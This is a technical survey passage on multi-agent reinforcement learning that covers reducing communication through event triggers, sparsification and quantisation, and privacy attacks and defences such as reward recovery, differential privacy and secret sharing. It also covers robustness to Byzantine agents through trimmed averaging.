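With event-triggered communication, an agent sends its parameters only when they differ enough from the version it last sent. *Event-Triggered Gossip for Distributed Learning* (2026) proposes this for distributed learning in general, on the grounds that consecutive models often differ very little.

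*FedCritic-MIMO* (2026) applies the idea to reinforcement learning, with mobile-network base stations that average their critics without a server. Each station and its neighbours keep an identical public copy of that station's critic. After learning, the station computes a score:

score = ‖ψ̃ − ψ̂‖ / ‖ψ̂‖ × (1 + adjustment for current conditions)

where ψ̃ contains the new parameters and ψ̂ the public copy. The station sends an update if the score reaches a threshold. With no adjustment and a threshold of 0.05, for example, it would send one after a change of 5%.

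If the threshold shrinks during training, the public copies follow the real critics more and more closely. A threshold that never falls below some minimum keeps reducing communication but leaves some permanent disagreement. Cheruiyot and colleagues describe thresholds that rise when communication takes more resources and fall when learning stalls.

Out-of-date copies can also bias the team's average. Suppose two agents have parameters of 4.05 and 0.02, and last sent 4 and 0. If each averages its current value with the other's old one, they get 2.025 and 2.01, and their total falls from 4.07 to 4.035. They can prevent this by using the public copies on both sides of the comparison:

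xᵢ ← xᵢ + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ (x̂ⱼ − x̂ᵢ)

With weights of one half, the agents then get 2.05 and 2.02, which preserves the total. This works whenever both agents on a link give it the same weight, because one agent gains what the other loses. It also requires the public copies to stay identical. A neighbour can't tell a lost update from one that was never sent, so agents on unreliable networks need acknowledgements or an occasional full update.

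Some event triggers control messages other than training traffic. In *Robust Event-Triggered Integrated Communication and Control with Graph Information Bottleneck Optimization* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), agents decide when to send summaries of their observations while acting together. Such triggers may reduce the traffic from sharing observations, but they don't reduce the traffic from parameter averaging.

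### Sparse messages and smaller critics

An agent can leave most of the parameters out of an update. *FedCritic-MIMO* keeps only the largest entries in each layer of the critic. Choosing them layer by layer ensures that a layer with small values still gets some updates.

For a critic with 100,000 parameters, sending 1% of the entries takes about 49,000 bits if each needs 32 bits for its value and 17 for its position. Sending the whole critic takes 3.2 million bits, about 65 times as much. If the agent sends changes relative to a public copy, whatever it leaves out remains part of the difference and can go into a later message, but small changes reach the neighbours late.

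Sparse messages alone don't reduce the number of communication rounds. Hairi and colleagues mention a method that sends a single entry of the critic at a time but still needs a round for every environment step. According to *Cooperative Multi-agent RL with Communication Constraints* (2026), most methods that compress messages still communicate at every iteration. This limits their benefit on networks where delays account for most of the communication time or packet headers make up most of the data sent.

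A smaller critic also shortens every message, but it may predict less accurately. *Nonparametric Bellman Mappings for Value Iteration in Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports this trade-off for agents that learn action-values together. Reducing the number of features from 500 to 300 lowered the total communication needed to reach a steady result but raised the final error.

The same experiments show that sending more kinds of information can reduce total communication. The agents exchanged action-value parameters and covariance matrices, which describe how their features vary together. A competing method exchanged only information about action-values and needed more than twice as much communication to reach the same error. Sharing the matrices less often reduced communication further.

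### Fewer bits per number

Quantisation rounds numbers so that they take fewer bits. With 4 bits, an agent can divide the range from −1 to 1 into 16 intervals and send only the interval's number, which leaves an error of at most 0.0625. If the sender and receiver both know that the value lies between −0.1 and 0.1, the same 4 bits leave an error of at most 0.00625.

*Adaptive Quantization Preserves Fast Rates for TD Learning over Rate-Limited Channels* (Maity and Mitra, 2026) uses this to get increasing accuracy from messages of constant size. An agent computes a TD correction from a large batch and sends only its difference from the previous one. These differences shrink as learning settles, so the agent and the receiver can narrow the range. The range must stay wide enough to avoid cutting off large changes, but any extra width wastes bits.

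For d critic parameters and m bits per parameter, the rounding error is at most √d / 2ᵐ times the radius of the range. With 100 parameters and 8 bits each, that is about 4% of the radius. Over T environment steps, the method needs about d log T bits in total, and the squared error still falls roughly as 1/T, as it does without quantisation. In the earlier methods that Maity and Mitra cite, total bits grew in proportion to T.

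The theorem covers one agent sending corrections to a server. It assumes a linear critic, a fixed policy, independent samples and a server that can reply with unlimited precision. On a peer network, every agent would have to compress its messages, and rounding errors could spread through the averaging. The result therefore shows that TD learning can work with very coarse messages, but it does not yet show that networked agents can train policies with them.

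### Compression also helps a central trainer

Quantisation also works with a server, so a fair comparison should compress both schemes. In the twenty-agent example, averaging critics after every tenth update and using 8 bits per number would reduce the traffic from 80 MB to 2 MB per update. But using 8 bits would also cut the traffic of a trainer with direct links from 3.4 MB to about 0.9 MB.

Communicating less often helps consensus more, because a critic stays the same size while unsent experience accumulates.

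## Finding out what the messages reveal

How much a message reveals has little to do with its length. A power producer may not mind sending its neighbours a large neural network, but a single number that shows its costs could help a rival outbid it.

### What needs protection, and from whom

An agent may want to hide its observations, actions, rewards or policy. For a power producer, the observations describe its plant, the actions are its output levels, the rewards depend on its costs, and the policy shows how it will respond to changes in demand. *Privacy-Engineered Value Decomposition Networks for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gohari, Hale and Topcu, 2023) gives the example of self-driving cars, whose data can reveal where people live and worship.

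Papers define privacy differently, so a method that meets one paper's definition can fail another's. Gohari and colleagues object to any disclosure of an agent's interactions with its environment. Chen, Zhou and colleagues treat actions, rewards and policies as sensitive but let every agent see the full state. In 2018, Zhang and colleagues claimed privacy only for rewards and policies.

Observers also differ in what they know. A central trainer knows whatever the agents upload. A neighbour receives messages and acts in the same environment, so it may also see the state and its teammates' actions. An eavesdropper may intercept messages on every link but know little about the environment. Someone who obtains a policy after training can study only its parameters or its behaviour. The table assumes a recipient that follows the algorithm correctly but analyses everything it receives.

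| Scheme | What the recipient gets | What else it may work out |
|---|---|---|
| CTDE with a central critic | The trainer gets observations, actions and rewards, and usually holds the policies | Little is left to infer |
| VDN, if agents keep their own networks | The trainer gets two predicted values per step | Something about the agent's situation |
| Critic consensus, action-value algorithm | Neighbours get the critic | Rewards, up to one constant |
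| Critic consensus, state-value algorithm | Neighbours get the critic, the reward model and the running average reward | Exact rewards |
| Policy consensus | Neighbours get the policy | Features of the place where the agent trained |
| Target consensus | Neighbours get the reward plus the discounted value of the next observation | The exact reward at the end of an episode, when no future value remains |
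| Reward consensus | Neighbours get the reward | Rewards of agents further away |

In CTDE, one trainer sees the agents' observations and actions, while in the 2018 algorithms every agent must see the full state and the joint action. If the agents belong to rival power producers, the trainer could be a neutral body bound by contract, but the other agents belong to competitors. Removing the trainer may therefore expose sensitive data to the companies with the most reason to misuse it.

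### Recovering rewards from critic messages

Zhang and colleagues support their privacy claim by stating that the shared reward model in the state-value algorithm "can not recover the individual reward function of others". This is true of the final model, which contains only the average of the agents' rewards. But a neighbour also sees how each agent's parameters change from one message to the next, and that change depends on the agent's own reward.

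Consider the action-value algorithm with a linear critic, whose prediction is φ(s, a)ᵀω for a list of features φ. In each step, the target agent i starts with parameters ωⁱ and sends

ω̃ⁱ = ωⁱ + β δⁱ φ(s, a)

Suppose a neighbour sees the state and the joint action, knows the mixing weights, and hears every message that the target hears. It can then recover the target's rewards as follows:

1. It calculates ωⁱ by taking the same weighted average of the previous round's messages as the target did.
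2. It subtracts ωⁱ from the target's new message, which leaves β δⁱ φ(s, a). All agents use the same learning rate β, and the neighbour can compute φ(s, a), so any non-zero entry gives the TD error δⁱ.
3. It rearranges the definition of the TD error to find how far the reward was above the target's running average: gⁱ = rⁱ − μⁱ = δⁱ − Q(s′, a′; ωⁱ) + Q(s, a; ωⁱ).
4. It works out how the running average changes, because the target's own update is μⁱ ← μⁱ + β gⁱ.

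Every reward is then known up to a single constant, the running average μ(0) at the start:

r(t) = μ(0) + g(t) + Σ β(k) g(k)

where the sum runs over the steps k before t. If the program starts the running average at zero, even that constant is known.

The table shows the calculation for the earlier example of two agents with identical critics and a learning rate of 0.1, and adds a second step.

| What agent 2 knows or calculates | Step 1 | Step 2 |
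|---|---|---|
| Agent 1's entry before learning | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| The same entry in agent 1's message | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| TD error (the change divided by 0.1) | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| Prediction for the next state and action | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Reward minus running average | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| Running average | μ(0) | μ(0) + 0.2 |
| Reward | μ(0) + 2 | μ(0) + 1 |

Agent 1's running average started at 1, so its rewards were 3 and 2. Agent 2 may not have the starting value, but it can calculate that the first reward was exactly 1 higher than the second.

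The unknown constant offers little protection. Suppose a producer's reward is minus its cost, and a rival infers rewards of −500 for 10 megawatt-hours and −620 for 12. Both figures may be wrong by the same amount, but the last 2 megawatt-hours still cost 120, or 60 per megawatt-hour. The rival needs to know this extra cost when bidding. If the rival knew one of the rewards from another source, it could also work out the constant.

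The state-value algorithm leaks more because agents also send their running averages. The target's message contains μ̃ⁱ = (1 − β)μⁱ + βrⁱ, so

rⁱ = ( μ̃ⁱ − (1 − β)μⁱ ) / β

With a running average of 1, a learning rate of 0.1 and a reward of 3, the target sends 1.2. The neighbour calculates (1.2 − 0.9) / 0.1 = 3, the exact reward. This doesn't require the state or the actions, so an eavesdropper who hears all the messages and knows the weights could do it too. Versions with discounted rewards don't send a running average, but their TD errors don't contain one either, so anyone who can also see the state can calculate exact rewards from the critic messages.

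The attack also applies to neural critics. The gradient of Q replaces φ(s, a), and a neighbour that knows the target's parameters can compute this gradient. Optimisers that rescale each parameter's step, which are common in deep learning, make the attack harder.

### When the observer lacks information

A neighbour has access to every message its target receives in a team of two, in a network where every pair has a link, or on a shared wireless channel without encryption. The same is true when the target is at the end of a line, because its only neighbour sends all the messages it receives. On a ring of four or more, each neighbour misses the message from the target's other neighbour, but the two can get the full set by pooling their messages.

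A single neighbour can also use its own critic to estimate the target's critic, since consensus keeps the two similar. In the earlier one-step task on a ring of four, agent 1 earned 8 and the others earned nothing. With a learning rate of 0.1, agent 1 would estimate agent 2's reward as −0.8 instead of 0. The estimate can be much more accurate if the critic is a table and the team rarely returns to the same entry. If the team doesn't visit an entry for ten rounds of averaging, the agents' disagreement about it shrinks by a factor of 59,049 on this ring.

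Hiding the state may not help if agents send their critics after every step. Each step changes a linear critic's parameters by a multiple of the sender's features, and many critics include a constant feature that always equals 1. If the parameters change by 0.23, 0.46 and −0.115, and the first belongs to the constant feature, a neighbour can divide by 0.23 to get features of 1, 2 and −0.5, which may be enough to identify the observation. The next message reveals the next observation in the same way, and the neighbour can then calculate the reward.

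Batching, as in the method of Chen, Zhou and colleagues, makes individual rewards harder to recover. A neighbour that knows the states and the target's critic can subtract the critic's predictions, but this leaves only the sum of r φ(s) over the batch. If the batch has more steps than the critic has parameters, there are too few equations to find each reward.

But this sum still reveals a lot about the reward function. Suppose the critic is a table and the target earns 2, 4 and 6 on three visits to state A and 5 on one visit to state B. The neighbour learns totals of 12 and 5, and therefore an average of 4 in A and the exact reward in B. For other linear critics, the neighbour can calculate the linear function of the features that best fits the target's rewards if the batch is varied enough. Since this critic doesn't take actions as input, the fit shows how rewards depend on the state but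 not how they depend on the target's actions.

When agents take several local steps between rounds, each message also combines many rewards. Varela and colleagues' agents average their parameters only once every ten episodes and don't see one another's observations, so a neighbour would have far more unknowns to solve for.

### Actions, policies and raw rewards

An agent that sees its teammates' actions can estimate their policies by counting how often they choose each action in each state. After 400 visits to the same state, the standard error of an estimated action probability is at most 2.5 percentage points, provided that the policy has barely changed in the meantime. For larger problems, the agent can train a network to imitate the actions. When all agents see the state and the joint action, they can therefore estimate each other's policies even if the parameters are kept secret. With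 policy consensus, neighbours receive the parameters directly, so they don't need to train an imitation.

In reward consensus, the first message each agent sends is its own unaveraged reward. Chen, Zhou and colleagues therefore have each agent add noise to its reward before sending it, and a variant in *Finite-Time Analysis of Fully Decentralized Single-Timescale Actor-Critic* does the same.

An exact average can reveal an agent's reward even if the agents see no intermediate messages. If two agents' average reward is 1 and one of them earned −1, that agent can work out that the other earned 3. In a larger team, all the agents but one could pool their rewards to work out the remaining agent's reward in the same way.

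### Reaching agents further away

Repeated averaging often fails to hide an agent's number from agents that aren't its neighbours. In the earlier ring of four, agent 1 held 8 and the others held 0. Agent 3, on the opposite side, first receives 0 from agent 2. After one round of averaging, it receives 2.67 from agent 2, which it knows is a third of the sum of the first three agents' original numbers. Since its own number and agent 2's were both 0, agent 1's must have been 3 × 2.67 = 8.

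On a ring of twenty agents, a curious agent can use the same kind of elimination to work out all nineteen other rewards after ten exchanges, although rounding errors grow with distance. This happens long before the team agrees on the average.

In *Privacy Attacks in Decentralized Learning*, El Mrini, Cyffers and Bellet (2024) turned this idea into a general attack. The attacker knows the network and the mixing matrix, and treats each message as a linear equation in the agents' private values. It solves these equations to find which values it can recover. The attacker can work out which agents are vulnerable before any messages arrive, because this depends only on the mixing matrix and the attacker's position.

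In random networks, a single attacker typically recovered many values from agents that were not its neighbours, and better-connected networks exposed more agents. The long-distance links that speed up consensus may therefore make it less private.

El Mrini and colleagues then attacked decentralised gradient descent, where new information enters at every step. They placed 31 learners in a line, each with one private image, and put the attacker at one end. The attacker recovered recognisable images from up to 28 links away when the learners trained a simple linear classifier, and up to 26 when they trained a small neural network. The conditions favoured the attacker, because training was already close to convergence and the learning rates were tiny, so each learner's gradient stayed nearly constant.

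*Topology-Based Reconstruction Prevention for Decentralised Learning* (Dekker, Erkin and Conti, 2023) studies agents that reveal only sums of their neighbours' values. Attackers can combine several sums to isolate a value that no single sum reveals. Three colluding attackers with 15 neighbours recovered at least one neighbour's value in 11.0% of cases, after an average of 8.8 rounds per attacker.

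Neither paper tested reinforcement learning, and there seem to be no published attacks on networked agents that learn this way. Their TD corrections vary much more than gradients near convergence, which should make the attack on gradient descent less accurate against these agents. But agents in the 2018 setting know the state and the joint action. With a linear critic, they therefore know the direction of everyone's correction but not its size, which could make these agents easier to attack than the image classifiers.

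### Recovering experience from gradients

*Gradient Inversion in Federated Reinforcement Learning* (He and Anle, 2025) describes an attack that tries to recover an agent's experience from the gradient of its value network, in a system with three agents and a central server. The attacker intercepts a gradient, guesses a state, action, reward and next state, and repeatedly adjusts the guess until it produces the same gradient.

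A matching gradient isn't always enough to identify the original experience, because different experiences can produce the same TD error. With a discount factor of 0.9, for example, a reward of 1 followed by a state worth 0 gives the same learning target as a reward of 0.1 followed by a state worth 1. The attack by He and Anle therefore penalises unlikely states, impossible rewards and transitions that contradict a model of the environment. The attacker needs such a model, a copy of the value network and 0.3% of the training data.

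| Transitions in the gradient | Squared error of recovered states, Hopper | Squared error of recovered states, Pong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000001 | 0.000008 |
| 5 | 0.00008 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 0.0003 | 0.044 |

Hopper is a simulated one-legged robot whose state is a short list of numbers, while the states in the video game Pong are images. In Pong, batches of more than three transitions often produced only noise. The experiments didn't go beyond ten transitions, so they provide little evidence about the batches of hundreds or thousands that many methods use.

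The attack could also work against critic consensus. A neighbour that knows the target's critic before and after a plain gradient step can calculate the gradient from the difference, so sending parameters instead of gradients doesn't prevent the attack.

### What a trained policy gives away

Some attacks use only the finished policy, so they threaten centrally trained agents as well. The tests below all involved single agents.

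In *How You Act Tells a Lot*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2019) tried to reconstruct floor plans from the policies of simulated robots that had learned to navigate them. The attacker generated possible plans, worked out the best policy for each, and repeatedly altered the plans whose policies most resembled the target's. On 20 plans, each a 7-by-7 grid, the attack recovered an average of 95.83% of the layout when the policy gave action probabilities, and 89.55% when it gave only the chosen action.

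Those figures overstate what the policy itself reveals. Random search, which scored plans against the policy in the same way, already reached 68.55% and 61.31%, and the attacker knew the goal's location, the reward function and some rules about the walls. The difference between the two versions still matters for policy consensus, because a neighbour with the policy's parameters can calculate all the action probabilities.

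Pan and colleagues also tested whether an attacker could tell which version of a robot or road a policy had trained on. Given five to nine candidates, the attacker identified the right one 81% to 94% of the time.

A membership inference attack tries to determine whether particular data were in a training set. Gomrokchi, Amin and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Temporally Correlated Data in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested one on three simulated robots. The attacker trained similar policies on data it knew, learned how their behaviour related to that data, and applied what it had learned to the target policy. Accuracy exceeded 84% for single trajectories and 97% for groups of trajectories. The target algorithm learns from stored data and favours actions like those in it, which probably makes its training data easier to recognise than that of other algorithms.

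Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that would explain observed behaviour. *How Private Is Your RL Policy?* (Prakash, Paruchuri and colleagues, 2021) used it on 24 small grid worlds to attack policies trained with differential privacy, which adds noise to limit what any one record can reveal. The attacker knew the environment and the policy. The error in the reconstructed rewards didn't depend on the strength of the privacy setting, and the paper concludes that these privacy methods fail to protect rewards.

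Another explanation is that the attack recovered little even from unprotected policies. In the deep-learning methods, the standard deviation of the noise ranged from 1 at the weakest private setting to 94,229 at the strongest. A policy trained at the strongest setting can hardly reflect the rewards, so similar errors at both extremes suggest the test wasn't sensitive enough. Some reconstructed maps showed the main obstacles and rewarding areas, but many reward functions can explain the same behaviour.

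*Preserving the Privacy of Reward Functions in MDPs through Deception* (2024) also used inverse reinforcement learning, against agents that acted to mislead observers. One existing method for hiding rewards still leaked them. A new method hid them better, even from observers who knew about the deception.

Behaviour should reveal less about private rewards in a cooperative team. A producer that has learned to maximise the team's average reward will sometimes accept a higher cost to save its partners more, so an observer who works backwards from its actions would recover something closer to the team's objective than to its own costs. The critic messages reveal more because each contains a correction based on the producer's own reward.

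## Protecting the messages and resisting false ones

Agents can reduce these leaks by adding noise to what they send, by using cryptography so that teammates learn only a total, or by sending something less revealing than rewards or parameters.

| Defence | What it hides | From whom | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise added to rewards | Exact rewards | Everyone who receives the messages | Less accurate learning |
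| Secret sharing or masks | Each agent's number, but not the total | Teammates, unless enough of them collude | More messages, or more rounds of averaging |
| Noise added during training | Any single episode | Anyone who studies the finished policy | Slower and less stable learning |
| Rankings instead of data | Observations, actions and the size of rewards | Teammates and the server that collects the rankings | Less information about what teammates need |

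None of these defences checks whether a message is true, and some of them make false messages harder to detect.

### Noise that multiplies the reward

In the method of Chen, Zhou and colleagues, an agent with reward r sends

r̃ = r(1 + e)

where e is normally distributed with mean zero and a standard deviation σ that the agent chooses. They write that a suitable σ keeps the reward unknown to other agents.

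Because the noise multiplies the reward, a reward of zero stays zero. A power producer that earns nothing while its plant is idle would therefore reveal every idle period. With σ = 0.5, the message also has the same sign as the true reward about 98% of the time.

Repetition weakens the protection further. If a certain state and joint action always give an agent a reward of 3, a single message with σ = 0.5 is typically off by 1.5, but the average of 100 such messages is off by only about 0.15. When states rarely repeat, a neighbour can instead fit a model of the agent's rewards to the noisy messages. Chen, Zhou and colleagues recommend large batches to average out the noise, but these also give a curious neighbour more messages.

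The agents also update their critics with their true rewards and then send the critics to their neighbours, so the noise does not protect these messages. Training the critics on the noisy rewards as well would fix this.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy sets a precise limit on what a message can reveal. Let f be a randomised procedure that turns a dataset into a message. It is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

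Pr[f(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε Pr[f(D′) ∈ S] + δ

for every set S of possible messages and every pair of datasets D and D′ that differ in one record. Here ε measures privacy loss and is unrelated to the target error ε of earlier sections. With ε = 1 and δ = 0, changing one record can make a message at most 2.7 times as likely. A small δ, such as 0.00001, allows for rare exceptions.

Multiplying rewards by noise doesn't meet this definition for any useful ε and δ. A reward of 0 always produces the message 0, but a reward of 1 has no chance of producing it, however large σ is.

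Adding noise works better because the noise doesn't depend on the reward. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, adding noise from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε makes a single reward ε-differentially private. *QuACK* (2024) uses this kind of noise for cooperative bandits, a simpler problem in which agents repeatedly choose among actions with unknown average rewards. The agents receive their rewards with the noise already added, so even they never learn the true values.

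How much noise is necessary depends on what counts as one record. Suppose that twenty agents each send 1,000 rewards between 0 and 1, with normally distributed noise added to each. A standard formula for the noise is

σ = √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) × Δ / ε

where Δ is the largest change that one record can make to an agent's whole list of rewards, measured as a straight-line distance. If a record is a single reward, Δ is 1. If it is something that affects every reward, such as a power plant's cost curve, Δ is √1000, or about 31.6. The table uses ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001.

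| | Protecting any one reward | Protecting the cost curve |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the noise in each message | 4.85 | 153 |
| Typical error in a neighbour's estimate of the agent's average reward | 0.15 | 4.85 |
| Typical error in the team's estimate of its average reward | 0.03 | 1.08 |

Protecting individual rewards reduces the team's accuracy only slightly, but a neighbour can still estimate an agent's average reward fairly well. Protecting the cost curve prevents this, but the team's own estimate is then off by more than the full range of the rewards. Reducing that error to 0.1 would take about 2,350 agents.

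Further rounds of averaging don't add to the privacy loss, because the agents only combine numbers that already contain noise. Sending the same reward again with fresh noise would add to the loss.

Noise can also be added to the policy updates. *Differentially Private Policy Gradient* (2025) does this for a single agent, first clipping each gradient to a maximum length. Good performance depends on balancing the noise against the size of the trust region, which limits how far the policy can move in one update.

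### Adding up numbers without revealing them

Cryptography can protect individual values while keeping the total accurate. In additive secret sharing, each agent splits its number into random pieces that add up to it and distributes them among the team. Gohari and colleagues use this technique to compute team totals.

Suppose three agents hold 7, 12 and −5. Arithmetic is modulo 100, so −5 becomes 95. Each agent chooses two pieces at random, calculates the third, keeps one piece and sends the other two.

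| | Piece for agent 1 | Piece for agent 2 | Piece for agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 splits 7 | 41 | 88 | 78 |
| Agent 2 splits 12 | 63 | 20 | 29 |
| Agent 3 splits 95 | 17 | 54 | 24 |
| Column total | 21 | 62 | 31 |

Each agent then announces its column total. The totals add up to 114, and the last two digits, 14, are the correct sum of 7, 12 and −5. Agent 2 learns that the other two numbers add up to 2, but nothing else about either of them.

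Two agents can still pool their numbers to find the third's, as with any exact sum. An eavesdropper who hears every message can also recover the numbers. For example, agent 1 announced 21 and received 63 and 17, so the piece it kept must be 41. The agents therefore need to encrypt the pieces they send.

Secret sharing also increases traffic. If twenty agents are all linked to one another, each sum takes 760 messages, 380 for the pieces and 380 for the column totals. With a central trainer, each agent would send its number and receive the total, which would take 40 messages.

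Masks that cancel out need fewer messages. Each pair of neighbours agrees on a random number, which one adds to its value and the other subtracts. Suppose agents 1, 2 and 3 hold the values 7, 12 and −5, and the masks are 30 for agents 1 and 2, 10 for agents 1 and 3, and 45 for agents 2 and 3. If the lower-numbered agent in each pair adds the mask, the agents send 47, 27 and −60, which still add up to 14. They can average these numbers by ordinary consensus. But if agent 3 drops out, the masks it shared with the other two no longer cancel, and they get a total of 74 instead of 19.

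Masks also slow down averaging because they have to be much larger than the values they hide. If they are 1,000 times as large, reaching the same accuracy takes about 6 extra rounds on a ring of four and about 210 on a ring of twenty.

### Training VDN without a trainer

Gohari and colleagues use secret sharing to decentralise VDN, the CTDE method that adds up the agents' values. As noted earlier, VDN's agents can keep their own networks and experience as long as they can compute the team's TD error. In privacy-engineered VDN (PE-VDN), each agent contributes one number to that error per time step:

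mᵢ = γ max Qᵢ(hᵢ′, a′) − Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ)

A training step works as follows:

1. The agents select the same random sample of past experience.
2. Each agent computes mᵢ for every time step in the sample and rounds it to a fixed number of decimal places.
3. The agents use secret sharing to add up these numbers.
4. Each agent adds the team reward to the sum, which gives the team's TD error, and uses the result to update its own network.

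Apart from rounding, these are the same updates a central trainer would make. The method assumes a common reward, but agents with private rewards could include them in mᵢ, and the sum would then contain the team's total reward.

PE-VDN also protects the agents' experience from anyone who later studies their policies. Each agent trains with DP-SGD, a differentially private method that clips gradients and adds noise to them.

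Gohari and colleagues tested PE-VDN on a StarCraft task in which three agents fight three enemies. Without the noise, it won about as often as ordinary VDN and more often than independent learners. With the noise, it reached about 80% of VDN's win rate at ε = 2.90 and δ = 0.00049. To get this result, the agents saved their networks whenever the win rate passed a rising threshold, and a penalty kept later versions close to the saved ones. The win rate of the networks still in training fluctuated a lot.

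An ε of 2.90 means seeing the policy can change an observer's odds that a particular episode was in the training data by a factor of up to about 18, apart from the exceptions that δ allows. This guarantee covers one episode at a time. A self-driving car's home address could affect many episodes, and with ten episodes the limit rises to about four trillion, which is too high to give the address any real protection.

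The guarantee also doesn't cover the sums that the agents compute during training, because these contain no noise. PE-VDN therefore protects individual values better in larger teams, where more agents would have to collude.

### Sharing only rankings

Ahmed and Ghasemi (2024), in *Privacy-Preserving Decentralized Actor-Critic for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, avoid sending rewards, values or parameters at all. In their method, PPDAC, agents tell one another only which periods of training they preferred:

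1. A server picks two periods of equal length, identified only by their time steps.
2. Each agent looks up its own data and scores each period by adding its rewards to the future reward its critic predicts at the end.
3. It reports which period scored higher, or a tie if the scores are close.
4. Each agent trains a model to predict, from its own observations and actions, which periods its teammates will prefer. The model's output serves as a cooperation reward.
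5. The agent trains its policy on its own reward and the cooperation reward, with a separate critic for each.

For more privacy, an agent can answer at random with probability ζ. This is known as randomised response. Since there are three possible answers, the agent gives the true one with probability 1 − 2ζ/3 and each of the others with probability ζ/3. The ratio of these probabilities gives the privacy loss per ranking:

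ε = ln((3 − 2ζ)/ζ)

| Chance of a random answer, ζ | Chance of the true answer | ε per ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 87% | 2.56 |
| 0.4 | 73% | 1.70 |
| 0.8 | 47% | 0.56 |

The privacy losses add up if several rankings depend on the same private fact. With ζ = 0.4, if an agent compared the same two periods five times, most of its answers would be true 88% of the time. Ahmed and Ghasemi acknowledge that repeated rankings of similar observations could reveal rewards when agents' observations overlap. They also note that teammates may infer an agent's intentions from the effects of its actions.

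The first test of PPDAC placed agents in separate rooms. In the simplest version, each of two agents had one lever that put a coin in the other agent's room and one that put a bomb there. Neither lever affected the agent's own room, so independent learners had no reason to prefer the helpful one and earned little. PPDAC agents learned to help each other even with ζ = 0.8, although they earned slightly less and learned a little more slowly than without random answers.

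In level-based foraging, PPDAC matched SEAC, a method whose agents share their observations, actions and rewards. PPDAC also did better than independent learning when every item needed two agents. These results come from only three runs per method, and the experiments didn't include a central critic or a consensus method that maximises the team's average reward.

Rankings also leave out how much each agent gains or loses. Suppose two teammates each earn 1 more in the first period than in the second, while a third earns 10 less. Two of the three prefer the first period, although the team earns 8 less in it. PPDAC may therefore work better for teams whose members have similar amounts at stake than for teams in which a few could lose a lot.

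### An agent that never updates

So far the agents have followed the algorithm, even if they were curious about one another's data. An agent that may send false messages or otherwise break the rules is called Byzantine. Plain averaging can fail even if such an agent only ignores its neighbours.

In the earlier ring of four agents, agent 1 started with 8, the others started with 0, and averaging brought all four to 2. Suppose agent 1 now keeps sending 8 and never updates.

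| Round | Agent 1 | Agents 2 and 4 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 8 | 2.67 | 0 |
| 3 | 8 | 4.44 | 2.96 |
| 10 | 8 | 7.22 | 6.90 |
| 20 | 8 | 7.91 | 7.87 |

The honest agents all move towards 8, because that is the only value at which they stop changing. Adding more honest agents slows this down but doesn't change the final value. An agent with a broken receiver could cause the same problem by accident.

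In *Adversarial attacks in consensus-based multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Figura, Kosaraju and Gupta (2021) studied how an adversarial agent affects the 2018 state-value algorithm. The adversary trains its critic and reward model on its own rewards, skips the averaging step and sends both models to its neighbours. With linear functions and shrinking learning rates, all the agents' critics and reward models converge to the adversary's. The honest agents then learn policies that serve the adversary's objective instead of the team's.

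They also trained five agents with neural networks on a 6-by-6 grid, where each agent had to reach its own target cell. Without an adversary, all five learned to do so. When one of the five was an adversary, it did well but the other four performed poorly. In the final positions shown for one run, only the adversary had reached its target.

### Trimming extreme values

A common defence is trimmed averaging, in which an agent discards the H highest and H lowest values it receives and averages the rest. Suppose five agents are all linked to one another. Four honest agents hold 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the fifth sends 100. The plain average is 22. With H = 1, each agent discards 1 and 100 and gets an average of 3, close to the honest agents' average of 2.5. Whatever the fifth agent sends, the trimmed average stays between 2 and 3.

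This requires a well-connected network. *Resilient Consensus-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (Figura, Lin and colleagues, 2021) assumes at most H Byzantine agents and a (2H + 1)-robust network. In such a network, for any two separate groups of agents, at least one group contains an agent with 2H + 1 or more neighbours outside its group. Every agent therefore needs at least three neighbours to resist one Byzantine agent and five to resist two. A ring isn't robust enough, because an agent whose neighbours hold a higher and a lower value would discard both. The condition is also difficult to check in large networks. Lee and Panagou note that the problem is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

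Trimming has a drawback even when all the agents are honest. Lee and Panagou explain that agents may discard different messages, so the columns of the mixing matrix no longer sum to one. Some agents' rewards then count for more than others'.

Trimming each critic or reward-model parameter separately can also fail, because parameters that look reasonable on their own may give bad predictions together. Figura, Lin and colleagues give an example in which three honest agents receive rewards of 1, 2 and 3 in one state, and a Byzantine agent repeatedly sends the same false parameters. Despite trimming, the honest agents' estimate of the average reward in that state rises above 3, the highest reward any of them receives.

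Their solution is to trim learning errors instead of parameters. For a linear critic with features φ and learning rate β, agent i estimates the TD error behind agent j's message as

δʲ ≈ φᵀ(ω̃ʲ − ωⁱ) / (β‖φ‖²)

where ω̃ʲ contains the parameters that agent j sent and ωⁱ contains agent i's own parameters before learning. The agent trims these estimates, averages the rest and uses the result to update its critic. A Byzantine agent can then influence its neighbours through only one number per message, however many parameters it sends.

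Under this method, the honest agents' policies converge to a neighbourhood of a local optimum if the Byzantine agents' policies eventually stabilise. This is weaker than the guarantee for a fully honest team, because the neighbourhood may contain noticeably worse policies.

### What no algorithm can guarantee

Hairi, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Hardness of Decentralized Multi-Agent Policy Evaluation under Byzantine Attacks*, prove that no algorithm can always learn the honest agents' exact average reward if even one agent may be Byzantine. Suppose four agents always earn 1, 2, 3 and 4, and consider two cases:

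- Agent 1 is Byzantine but follows the algorithm as if it were honest. The honest average is (2 + 3 + 4)/3 = 3.
- Agent 4 is Byzantine but follows the algorithm as if it were honest. The honest average is (1 + 2 + 3)/3 = 2.

Agents 2 and 3 receive the same messages in both cases, so they must reach the same answer in both, and that answer is wrong in at least one case. More links wouldn't help, because every agent in the proof can already communicate with every other.

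A second theorem covers algorithms that optimise only a weighted average of the honest agents' rewards. If h agents are honest and up to f may be Byzantine, no algorithm can guarantee that more than h − f honest agents have nonzero weight. With ten agents, two of them Byzantine, up to two of the eight honest agents may therefore have zero weight.

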